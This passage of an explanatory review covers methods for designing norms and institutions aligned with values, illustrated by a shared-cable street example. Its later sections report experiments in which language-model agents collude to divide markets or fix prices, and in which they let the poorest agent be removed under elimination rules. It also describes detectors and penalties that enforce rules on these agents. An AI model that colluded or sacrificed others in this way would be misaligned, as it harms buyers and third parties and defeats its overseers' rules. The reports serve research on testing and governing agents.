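| Both charge | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Totals after a round of holding back and a round in which only A charges | 15, 6 | 7, 3 | 10, 4 |
| Inequality of these totals | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Inequality here is the gap between the totals divided by the larger total, as in the "equal totals" reading of equality. The one-third tax shrinks both totals in the same proportion, so inequality stays at 0.60. The tax would affect this measure only if the council spent the revenue. Returning the 7 euros in equal shares, for instance, would reduce inequality to 0.44.

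The stepped tax does slightly better on equality, but it leaves two households that both hold back with less money, which the measure does not reflect. They now keep 3 euros each, the same as if both had charged. A household also still keeps more by charging, with 4 euros instead of 3 if its neighbour holds back and 3 instead of 0 if its neighbour charges.

Sierra and colleagues then ranked the taxes from A's point of view, using the four readings of equality described earlier. The two mixed readings, "equality without loss" and "gain without inequality", gave identical results.

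| Behaviour | Equal totals | Mixed readings | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always holds back, B acts at random | Stepped tax best | No difference | No tax best, stepped tax worst |
| A acts at random, B always holds back | Stepped tax best | No difference | No difference |
| A acts at random, B always charges | Stepped tax best | Stepped tax best | One-third tax worst |
| Both act at random | No difference | No difference | No difference |

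Someone with a mixed reading of equality favours the stepped tax only if the neighbour always charges and so gets ahead. A council therefore can't say which tax aligns with equality until it specifies whose reading it is using and how it expects people to behave.

The results also depend on details of the set-up. All four formulas use ratios, so if A starts with nothing and always holds back, all three taxes should tie on own gain. The top row ranks the taxes, which suggests that the simulated households started with some savings. Sierra and colleagues attribute the ties in the bottom row to random play leading to an egalitarian society, but it does so only on average. Over the 16 equally likely two-round histories that start from nothing, average inequality is 0.46 without a tax and 0.41 with the stepped tax.

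For "equal totals", the degree also doesn't reflect what happens in the middle of a path. Each step's score is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it, so the intermediate states cancel out. A path where a household falls far behind for eight rounds and catches up in the tenth gets the same score as one where it never falls behind.

### Why equal weights mislead

The definition gives every path the same weight. Sierra and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest giving improbable paths less weight when the designer knows the probabilities. This correction matters a lot because incentives work mainly by making some paths less likely.

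The equal-weight measure misjudges the 4-euro levy on charging because it leaves out the change in behaviour that the council introduced the levy to produce. It treats all four outcomes of a round as equally likely, which gives a household average savings of 4.5 euros per round without the levy and 2.5 euros with it, so the levy appears to cost households almost half their savings. But self-interested programs always charge without the levy and always hold back with it, so the levy raises savings from 3 euros to 6.

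A designer therefore needs a model of how agents respond to each norm, and the degree of alignment is only as reliable as that model.

### Searching for the best set of norms

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, let a computer search for norms. Their model society has 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. The model divides them by wealth into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to avoid tax in every round, and the rest always pay. The search adjusts four norms, with twelve numbers between them:

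- **Taxes:** the share of its wealth that each group pays into a common fund.
- **Redistribution:** the share of the fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%.
- **Detection:** the probability of catching an evader in a given round, which can't exceed 50%.
- **Fines:** what a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Montes and Sierra measure the alignment of a set of norms by scoring only the final state, after ten rounds, and averaging over 500 runs. They score equality as 1 − 2*G*, where *G* is the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality. They take "fairness" to mean that evasion should not be profitable, and score it as twice the share of evaders in the poorest group, minus 1. To combine the two scores, they multiply them and make the result negative if either score is negative.

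The search for norms uses a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with 100 random sets of norms. It repeatedly draws two sets and keeps the better one, then mixes the numbers in the sets it kept to produce new ones. The best five sets of each generation pass to the next unchanged.

| Norms optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No norms) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
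| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of equality and fairness | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms for equality tax every group at 20% to 35% and return the money roughly evenly, so the rich pay more than they get back. They also allow most evaders to end up as the richest agents.

The norms for fairness tax the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tend to be, at around 70% and send most of the money to the middle groups. The poorest group pays only 1% but receives only 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there. However, that group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 agents who paid all their taxes are trapped with them. The fairness score doesn't account for those agents, so a council that saw only the score of 0.93 might adopt rules that few residents would call fair.

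### How much each norm contributes

The score of a set of norms doesn't show which norms are responsible for it. Montes and Sierra use the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose detection alone raises alignment by 0.2, because caught evaders at least pay their tax. Suppose also that fines alone achieve nothing, because no evader has to pay one, and that both together raise alignment by 0.6. If the council introduces detection first, detection adds 0.2 and fines add 0.4. If it introduces fines first, fines add 0 and detection adds 0.6. The Shapley value is each norm's average contribution over the possible orders, which is 0.4 for detection and 0.2 for fines.

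For a norm *i* in a set of *n* norms, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |*M*|! (*n* − |*M*| − 1)! / *n*! · [Algn(*M* with *i*) − Algn(*M*)],

where the sum covers every combination *M* of the other norms and |*M*| is the number of norms in it. To remove a norm, Montes and Sierra set its numbers to values that leave everybody's wealth unchanged, such as a tax rate of zero.

| Norms optimised for | Taxes | Redistribution | Detection | Fines |
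|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Combined score | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The values in a row should add up to the improvement over having no norms. For equality, the improvement is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61, and taxes account for most of it. For fairness, redistribution contributes about as much as the two norms aimed at evaders, which confirms that the rules punish evaders partly by keeping money away from everyone around them.

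A norm may raise alignment in some combinations and lower it in others, so that its contributions cancel out. Abolishing taxes could therefore still have an effect, even though their value in the bottom row is 0.00. A zero proves that a norm is useless only if adding a norm to any combination never lowers alignment, and Montes and Sierra found that this holds only for the norms optimised for equality.

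### Two values under one set of norms

Montes and Sierra call two values *compatible to degree d* under a set of norms if the set's alignment with each is at least *d*. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree −0.28 under the norms for equality and 0.60 under the norms for fairness. So whether two values conflict can depend on the rules as well as on the values.

Montes and Sierra also searched for the norms with the highest compatibility, which reached 0.74 for both values. This approach protects the value that scores lowest, much as egalitarians protect the people who are worst off. Compared with the norms for the combined score, these norms score 0.14 lower on fairness and 0.03 higher on equality, and Montes and Sierra concede that this may not be much of an improvement. Oddly, the resulting society scores 0.74 for equality even though it splits into a richer and a poorer cluster,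 with all the evaders in the poorer one. The score is still this high because wealth varies little within each cluster.

In this model, fines don't deter anyone, because evaders always try to evade regardless of the fine. Detection and fines can only move money between agents. Montes and Sierra kept the evaders' behavior fixed to make the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on the mix of agents and how they make decisions.

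### Choosing norms from a list

A council often has to choose which draft rules to adopt. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) treats this choice as an optimisation problem. In its example, agents walk along a path and may find litter in their way. The designer values civility more than timeliness and has three draft norms to choose from.

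| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clear litter in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clear all the litter they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The method works as follows:

1. Judge each action under each value, once for doing it and once for not doing it. For civility, clearing litter in one's way scores 0.8 if an agent does it and 0 if not.
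2. Turn the judgements into scores for norms. An obligation gets half the difference between the two judgements, here (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's score, between 0 and 1, which the designer chooses. The table uses 1.
3. Give each value a weight. The least important value gets 1, and every other value gets 1 plus the weights of all the values below it. Timeliness therefore gets 1 and civility 2, and a third, more important value would get 4.
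4. Add up the weighted scores. For clearing litter in one's way, this is 2 · 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.
5. Find the combination of norms with the highest total that contains no incompatible or redundant pair.

The last step is a *binary integer program*. Each norm has a variable *x* that is 1 if the designer adopts it and 0 if not, and the program maximises

0.3*x*₁ + 0*x*₂ − *x*₃,

subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1, *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≤ 1 and *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 1. It adopts only the duty to clear litter in one's way. Standard software can solve such programs for longer lists.

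A ranking can place civility above timeliness without specifying how much more it matters. The program's choice of norm depends on that weight, which the designer never chose. The program would adopt the same norm for any weight of civility between 1.25 and 5. Below 1.25 it would not require agents to clear any litter, and above 5 it would make them clear all the litter they see. Since the weights double with each extra value, the most important of four values would count eight times as much as the least important, even if nobody thinks it should.

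Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to answers from the European Values Study. The resulting recommendations were to permit divorce and adoption by homosexual couples in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and to prohibit both in Albania. This example, which they offer as an illustration, reveals a danger in the method. The survey recorded people's moral opinions, not their views on whether the law should forbid anything. Because the score for a ban in this example is the exact opposite of the score for a permission, even slight net disapproval produces a ban. A designer could prevent this by protecting certain choices with a fixed constraint, like the rights in Sen's theorem, before maximising anything.

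### When norms interact

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar note another drawback of adding up scores. In their 2018 method, the designer directly scored each norm under each value, and several mediocre norms could together outscore one that promoted the most important value.

Suppose safety has a weight of 2 and convenience a weight of 1. A rule that guarantees power for the neighbour's dialysis machine promotes safety by 0.5 and scores 1. Six charging rules, all incompatible with the guarantee, promote convenience by 0.2 each. Together they score 1.2, so the program drops the guarantee.

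Serramia and colleagues now prefer a method without numbers. It ranks norms by the most important values they promote or demote, then ranks sets of norms by the best norms in them. No number of small conveniences could then displace the guarantee. Designers may also find it easier to say that a norm promotes safety than to give the degree as 0.5. But a rule that hardly improves safety could take precedence over one that makes everybody's life much easier, unless the designer uses labels for different degrees of promotion.

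Neither method detects norms that work separately but fail together. Suppose the 4-euro levy is in force, and the council wants to add two 60-cent bonuses for charging in the cheap hour, one to encourage wind power use and one to relieve the evening peak. Without the levy, a program gains 3 euros by charging. With the levy and one bonus, it would lose 40 cents, so it doesn't charge. With the levy and both bonuses, it gains 20 cents, so both programs charge and each household ends up with 20 cents instead of 6 euros. The levy works with either bonus alone, so checking for incompatible pairs would not reveal the problem.

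Simulating whole sets of norms, as Montes and Sierra do, would reveal the problem, as long as the simulated programs respond to money. A designer could combine the two approaches, using the optimisation to shorten a long list of drafts and a simulation to test the few sets that remain.

### Budgets that count votes and values

In participatory budgeting, cities usually fund projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) instead selects projects with an optimisation like the one for norms, but with a spending limit and two objectives: the number of votes for the chosen projects and how well those projects match the city government's values.

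About 40,000 people took part in Barcelona's round for 2020–2023, which distributed 30 million euros among ten districts. The researchers inferred the government's values from its spending plan. Ecology accounts for 247 million of the 2,066 million euros they counted, so it gets a weight of 0.12, while sport gets 0.01. A project's alignment is the sum of the weights of the values it falls under.

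To balance the two objectives, they discard every selection that another beats on one objective and at least matches on the other. They then choose the selection with the largest product of votes and alignment, a rule the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. Three possible selections for the district of Les Corts show how the method works.

| Selection | Votes | Alignment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
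| Most votes | 8,241 | 1.63 | 13,433 |
| Nash rule | 7,977 | 1.71 | 13,641 |
| Highest alignment | 6,548 | 1.76 | 11,524 |

An advantage of using the product is that the units don't matter, since doubling every alignment score would double every product. The researchers also tried a rule that aims for the same percentage of the maximum on both objectives, with similar results. In Barcelona, the Nash rule achieved on average 98.3% of the maximum votes and 96.6% of the maximum alignment. In Warsaw's 2021 round, the figures were 97.3% and 96.5%.

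Much of the improvement over current practice comes from maximising votes, without considering values. In the district of Sants, the current practice of going down the list funded five projects with 12,961 votes. Maximising votes within the same budget would have funded eleven, with about 21,500 votes and 87% of the maximum alignment. Adding the government's values through the Nash rule changed only one of the eleven, replacing a traffic-calming project with a pedestrianisation project that had 378 fewer votes.

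The test also made agreement between the objectives more likely, because it never counted a project as harming a value. Serramia and colleagues mention that pedestrianising a city centre promotes environmentalism but demotes mobility. If such harms had received negative scores, votes and values might have conflicted more often.

Abia and colleagues say this study uses a value system that represents society. But the researchers took the values from government spending and did not ask the residents who did not take part in the vote. They argue that an elected government can legitimately speak for those residents. That seems reasonable, but spending is a poor guide to a government's priorities. Healthcare, for instance, gets a weight of only 0.01 in Barcelona, probably because Spain's regional governments run most of the health service.

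### Environments in which aligned behaviour pays

Programs that learn by trial and error may find ways of acting that no designer considered. Rodriguez-Soto et al., in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, therefore change the environment so that an agent pursuing its own objective is guaranteed to learn ethical behaviour. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives several separate rewards for each action instead of one. Here, one reward represents the agent's own objective and the other an ethical value. The designer then combines them into a single reward,

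*R* = *R*(own) + *w* · *R*(ethical),

with a weight *w* large enough to make ethical behaviour the best choice.

The levy on the shared cable works the same way. Let the ethical reward be −1 for charging and 0 for holding back. Charging gains a program 3 euros whatever its neighbour does, so holding back is best if *w* is greater than 3. The levy of 4 euros corresponds to *w* = 4.

A large enough weight always exists for a single agent with a finite number of possible policies. Among the policies with the highest ethical score, take the one that gives the agent the most reward of its own. Let δ be the smallest amount by which any less ethical policy falls short of that score, and let *G* be the most that such a policy could add to the agent's own reward. If *w* is greater than *G*/δ, the ethical loss outweighs the gain for every less ethical policy. In the street example, *G* is 3 and δ is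 1, so any weight above 3 is enough.

This argument holds only if the ethical reward captures what the value requires, the agent finds the best policy for the combined reward, and the designer knows how much the agent could gain by acting unethically. If charging gained a program 5 euros instead of 3, for instance, *w* would have to be greater than 5, and the levy of 4 euros would be too small. A designer who trains the agents can set their rewards directly, but in an open system, where anybody can connect a program, the designer can only use consequences that the programs' owners care about, such as money.

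*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the guarantee to several agents learning together and illustrates it with a game in which agents gather apples. The method first computes an ethical equilibrium, then a weight for the ethical reward. The guarantee covers one family of environments, which the paper calls ethical multi-objective Markov games.

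With several agents, a large weight is not always enough. Suppose the street's council replaces the levy with a bonus of 100 euros for each household on every night that both programs hold back. It is then an equilibrium for both to hold back, but also for both to charge, because a program that held back alone would save nothing instead of 3 euros. No bonus of this kind, however large, would remove the bad equilibrium. The levy removes it because each program's levy depends only on its own action.

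Later work relaxes some of the limits. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, handles several values in order of priority. In its example of a self-driving car, what the car learns to do depends on how the designer ranks safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective). The paper also measures how the computation needed for the guarantee changes as the number of values increases. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, uses deep learning to approximate the method. An approximate weight may be too low, so a designer who uses one should still test the trained agents.

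Once the designer combines the rewards into a single total, that total doesn't show how much of one value an agent gave up for another. For this reason, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the rewards separate and considers every policy that no other policy beats on all of them. A council could then see the available trade-offs before choosing one.

### Violations that nobody detects

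A rule designed to create the right incentives can fail to do so if the system doesn't detect violations. Even an electronic institution can block only the actions that pass through its software. If a household can charge its battery through an ordinary socket, the street needs a meter that can detect that charging.

Suppose the meter detects charging with probability *q*. A program that charges then pays 4*q* euros on average, so it refrains only if 4*q* is greater than 3, which requires a detection rate above 75%. If the meter detects only half of the violations, the levy has to be above 6 euros.

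False alarms require a higher levy. If the meter also wrongly reports 10% of the nights on which a program holds back, holding back reduces the probability of paying by only 0.4, so the levy has to be above 7.50 euros. At that level, a household that never breaks the rule pays 75 cents a night on average. A better meter would reduce this cost, but it would also record more about what people do at home, and some residents may value their privacy more than the savings.

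Poor detection also misleads the council about how well the rule works. Suppose the council knows that programs charged 100 times a month before the levy. They now charge 40 times, but the meter misses half of these, so the council sees only 20 and thinks the levy has cut charging by 80%, when the real cut is 60%. The total load on the cable would be better evidence, because charging a battery always adds to it.

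## Testing whether the rules produce the values

Montes and Sierra wrote the behaviour of the agents in their tax model, so the model's alignment scores can't reflect a response that nobody anticipated. To find out whether a rule produces the value it is meant to promote, a tester has to let agents choose their own responses and observe the results.

To test whether a rule produces a value, a tester can give the same agents the same task twice and change only that rule. Comparing two systems that already have different rules is not enough. If a street with a levy has fewer overloads than a street without one, the levy may have worked, or the street with the levy may have more batteries. Repeating the task is difficult with people, who remember the first attempt, but easy with AI agents, because the tester can reset them.

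*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) ran such a test in a market where language models played four buyers and four sellers. The buyers valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and supplying it cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the best three trades would yield a total gain of 120. The traders achieved 88.6% of this gain when a central procedure matched sealed bids with sealed offers, and 56.4% when they met in random pairs and each side made one proposal. The rules also affected who gained. Buyers got 84% of the gain when sellers posted the prices, but only 14% when buyers posted them.

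### Who bears a loss

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) turned this method into a safety test. Red-teaming usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In institutional red-teaming, the tester keeps the agents, their goals and the task fixed, and looks for rules under which the agents behave unsafely.

In Chen's game, three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to pay a target amount into a common fund. Their instructions are to survive and become the richest. If the fund is still short after the last round, the game removes everyone. After an earlier round that falls short, one of five rules applies:

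- **All or nothing:** nobody leaves before the end.
- **Random:** the game removes one agent at random.
- **Vote:** the agents vote one of their number out.
- **Poorest:** the game removes the agent with the least left.
- **Richest:** the game removes the agent with the most left.

An agent that leaves takes its remaining resources with it. In a real system, removal might mean slowing an agent down or switching it off.

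Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents have 11 units between them, so they could meet the target at once and everybody would survive. Under the "poorest" rule, they can also contribute nothing, let the game remove the agent with 1 unit, and contribute later. They gain no resources by waiting, but contributing early is risky because if the agent with 5 units contributed all 5 and the others contributed nothing, it would become the poorest and the game would remove it.

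Chen paired all 19 ways of dividing 12 whole units among three agents with every target from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts. Seven language models played each context under each rule four to six times, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average percentage of agents that the game removed.

| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
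| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing only the rule moved this percentage by 22 points (GPT-4.1 nano) to 58 points (Claude Haiku 4.5). No rule was safest for every model. Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four other models. Where this rule failed, agents tried to avoid finishing richest instead of filling the fund, and each removal took away resources the fund needed.

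Chen concludes that there is no safe default. That seems a little strong, since "all or nothing" was safest for six of the seven models. It would be a sensible rule to try first, though it removes everyone at once when it fails.

The "poorest" rule was not clearly the safest for any model in any of the 228 contexts, and under it the game removed a poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model. Whether it is worse than the "richest" rule depends on the value a designer wants to serve, so running more games would not settle the question. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the game removed 19% of agents on average under the "poorest" rule and 42% under the "richest" rule. A council that wanted as few losses as possible would prefer the "poorest" rule, while one that wanted to protect the worst off might accept more losses to avoid it.

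### The "safe" reference

Chen also compares the models with simulated agents that play cooperatively. Among the stable outcomes that a rule allows, these agents aim for the one with the most survivors, and then for one in which nobody exploits a poorer or richer agent. They choose at random 10% of the time. The difference between a model's losses and theirs is the *institutional alignment gap*. Under the "poorest" rule, all seven models did worse than the simulated agents, by 11 to 67 percentage points.

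Raw losses are a better guide than the gap for comparing rules, because the gap also depends on the reference agents' losses, which range from 4% under the "poorest" rule to 79% under the random one. GPT-4.1 mini lost 16% of agents under the "poorest" rule and 13% under the random one, but its gap was +12 points under the former and −65 under the latter.

The reference also contains a value judgement, because it puts the number of survivors before everything else. Someone who agrees with Diamond that a fair chance matters in itself might want a reference that gives every agent the same risk, even if fewer survive.

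### Telling agents who will lose

Chen then tested whether the "poorest" rule does harm because of its effects or because of what the agents read about it. GPT-5.1 played single-round games in 17 contexts. When the instructions said that the poorest agent would be removed, the game removed a poorest agent 81% of the time. When Chen deleted that sentence and left the payoffs unchanged, the figure fell to 22%, and average payments into the fund rose from 29% of the target to 129%.

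Chen attributes the difference to naming the loser. However, deleting the sentence also stops the agents from knowing who will lose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the information. Another of Chen's tests suggests that the information matters more. In three-round games, replacing dramatic wording with neutral wording that still identified the loser hardly changed the result (84%, compared with 87%).

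Hiding the rule is not a lasting solution. In three-round games without the sentence, the game still removed a poorest agent 65% of the time, because agents worked out the target from the first removal. Under the "richest" rule, a rich agent that knows it is at risk may fill the fund to save itself, and hiding the rule removed this benefit. Residents also can't easily object to a rule they haven't seen.

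Identifying the loser can also have the opposite effect. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let language models manage a shared fishery and vote on laws written as computer code. The same law for expelling a member won approval 8% of the time when a preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. The results may differ because agents in Chen's game could let the rule take effect, whereas Rehm's agents had to vote for the expulsion. A tester should therefore treat the text of a rule, and of any ballot about it, as part of the rule.

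### A written ban and an enforced one

A designer also needs to know whether agents will follow a rule when they have strong reason to break it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper one is different for each firm. The firms can't talk to each other, but both can charge more if each makes only the product that costs it less.

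The table shows three possible outcomes, calculated from these costs and a price of 100 dollars minus half the total quantity sold. The last row is close to what Lin and colleagues often saw in the 2024 experiment that this one builds on.

| | Units of cheaper product, per firm | Units of other product, per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.33 | 1,444 |
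| Market fully divided | 60 | 0 | 70.00 | 1,800 |
| Market mostly divided, high output | 80 | 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes, running each 90 times. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's instructions included a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. The third enforced penalties through a *governance graph*. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, describes this graph as a formal map of who can act, what others can observe, which actions have a cost, and how the system records and reviews evidence.

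In the experiment, the graph was part of a public file, fixed before the first round, that listed each standing a firm could have and the permitted moves between standings. Enforcement worked as follows:

1. A detector reads the quantities both firms have produced. It looks for firms changing their output together, output staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. It is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, not a language model.
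2. If the figures cross a threshold, the detector opens a case and attaches the evidence.
3. A second program, the controller, checks that the public file allows the proposed penalty. A firm first gets a warning, then a fine, and finally a suspension, during which it can't produce anything. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of 200 dollars.
4. The controller records the decision in a log that allows additions but no changes. Both firms receive a notice of their standing and advice on how to improve it.
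5. A firm that behaves better for two rounds earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expire.

As with the levy, the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. In the table, dividing the market earns a firm 356 dollars more per round than competing. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 dollars is 630 dollars, so the expected fine outweighs the gain if the detector catches the firm more than about 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, a detection rate of 20% is enough.

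The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings of the three models tested. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the score of two Grok-4 Fast firms from 3.20 to 2.40, but two GPT-5 Mini firms scored higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

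Written rules do sometimes work. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (X, 2026) tested agents on a task about passing confidential files between organisations and found no violations in 384 trials when the agents had only a detailed written rule.

### Fines or advice?

Enforcement in the Cournot study included both fines and notices that told firms to diversify across products. Because the collusion score depends on how far firms diversify, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from the advice. A fourth regime, with the notices but no fines, would help to separate their effects.

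*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides some evidence that penalties can work without advice. Two language-model sellers set prices under instructions that stressed protecting profits. Without regulation, their average price was 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A written warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%, and a penalty that grew with past overcharging reduced it to 8%. The penalised agents saw only their lower profits, and Garra found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. Adding a third seller with random prices had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level. The study used one model and only seven runs per condition, so these percentages are rough.

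### What the collusion score leaves out

Garra measured prices, whereas the Cournot score measures only how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product. A market can therefore score as collusive even when its prices are low. By the study's thresholds, the last row of the market table counts as severe collusion, yet buyers pay 57.50 dollars, less than the 63.33 they would pay under ordinary competition.

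The profits don't show that buyers paid too much either. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 dollars per run. Competing firms would together earn 2,889 dollars per round, and so would match that total in about 27.6 rounds. The colluding firms earned more than competitors would have only if a run had fewer than 28 rounds, and runs may have been longer, since the agents' instructions had room for a history of 30 rounds. The study is therefore weak evidence that buyers benefited, although it is strong evidence that the firms stopped dividing the market.

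Even when firms fully divide the market, the harm depends on whose gains count. For each product, buyers lose 444 dollars per round and firms gain 356, so the total falls by only about 3%. The fall is small because each firm now makes only what it can make cheaply. A council that put buyers first would think this worth a system of fines, but one that cared only about the total might not.

The researchers tuned the penalties in preliminary runs and fixed them before collecting the final results. This keeps them from picking penalties that happen to make the final results look good, but the score could still fail to measure the harm. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) instead tests for the enforcement that keeps a cartel together, which could help distinguish firms that sustain a collusive arrangement from firms that specialise because it is cheaper.

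### Better rules or better models

If a system performs badly, its designer can change the rules or use a more capable model. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared these options. In one task, a group had to find the right answer among 12 candidates using 16 clue cards. In the best arrangement, four workers received four different cards each, and the system checked their reports against the cards before entering them in a shared table. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right every time with this arrangement, but only 26% of the time when three workers received two cards each. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B, using the same number of model calls without the arrangement, scored 58 percentage points below the small model's best result.

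Matching the number of calls ruled out extra computation as the explanation for the result. Han also tested deliberately broken versions of the rules to check that the benefit came from the intended feature. For example, checking a report against its source raised accuracy by 50 points compared with checking only its format.

In a simulation with dishonest reporters, inspecting 10% of reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. But when inspectors couldn't recognise a false report, penalties of any size had no effect. This follows from the set-up, since a penalty applies only when an inspector identifies a lie. When Han replaced the simulated reporters with language models, the models never misreported in 2,400 decisions, so the evidence that inspections help comes only from the simulated reporters.

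The advantage of better rules also shrank with some stronger models. Across three other tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the better rules because it could infer the same information from the raw material. Gemini 2.5 Pro could infer some of it, and DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a great deal from the rules. Upgrading the model may therefore make a rule unnecessary.

On the street with the shared cable, a more capable battery program can't protect a neighbour's dialysis machine if it has no information about the machine, so a rule about reporting medical equipment could do more good than a better model. A better model also wouldn't stop two self-interested programs from both charging. However, Han's tasks have correct answers, so they can't be used to test whether a system is pursuing an aim that people share.

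### Simulated residents

When the agents in a system are AI programs, testers can try the rules on those programs. But residents also respond to rules, and testers may be tempted to simulate them with language models.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game that other researchers had already tried with people. Each player decides how many of 20 tokens to put into a common fund, and can join a group whose members may spend tokens to reward or punish one another. People contributed 18.3 tokens on average, compared with 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 5.4 for OpenAI's o1-mini.

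Human and Llama groups both kept contributions high, but people used punishment far more. People punished about 170 times for every 100 rewards, while Llama punished about 6 times. A council that tested a ban on punishment with Llama might therefore conclude that the ban would do no harm, even if real residents relied on punishment to keep neighbours contributing.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models and people in strategic games. Models tended to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people were. In one study of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Such differences would make many rules look better in simulation than they would be in practice. Newer models may differ from people in other ways, so a tester can't apply a fixed correction.

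### Testing against a real population's values

The researchers in these experiments chose survival, competitive markets and correct answers as aims without first asking a population what it values. Those aims are reasonable, and the results show that rules can change outcomes a great deal, but not that a particular society wants those outcomes. It is also easier to tell whether a value has been realised in a game with three agents and one kind of loss than on a street where people care about savings, privacy and fairness at once.

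Suppose the council wants to know whether the 4-euro levy makes the street fairer by the residents' own standards. Before the test, it would have to ask residents what would count as success or failure. It should also ask people without batteries, such as the nurse with the electric car. If residents understand fairness in different ways, the council should report a separate result for each interpretation instead of averaging the results.

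The council could then use simulation to eliminate the worst rules. It should test the same versions of the battery programs that residents will have, with the same instructions. Chen recommends approving a rule only for the models and conditions tested, and repeating the test whenever the model, instructions, resources or rule change. The simulation must also run long enough for programs to adapt and for rare failures to appear. If 300 independent evenings pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or nearly four evenings a year.

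Real streets are necessary to find out how people respond. The council could assign streets at random to four versions:

- no levy;
- a written request not to charge at full power in the cheap hour;
- the request, with a notice whenever a household ignores it;
- the request and notices, with the levy.

Comparing each version in this list with the next would show what the request, the notices and the money each contribute. Because households on the same street affect one another, the council should assign whole streets to versions at random and analyse the results by street. Forty streets with 30 households each would provide 40 independent observations, not 1,200.

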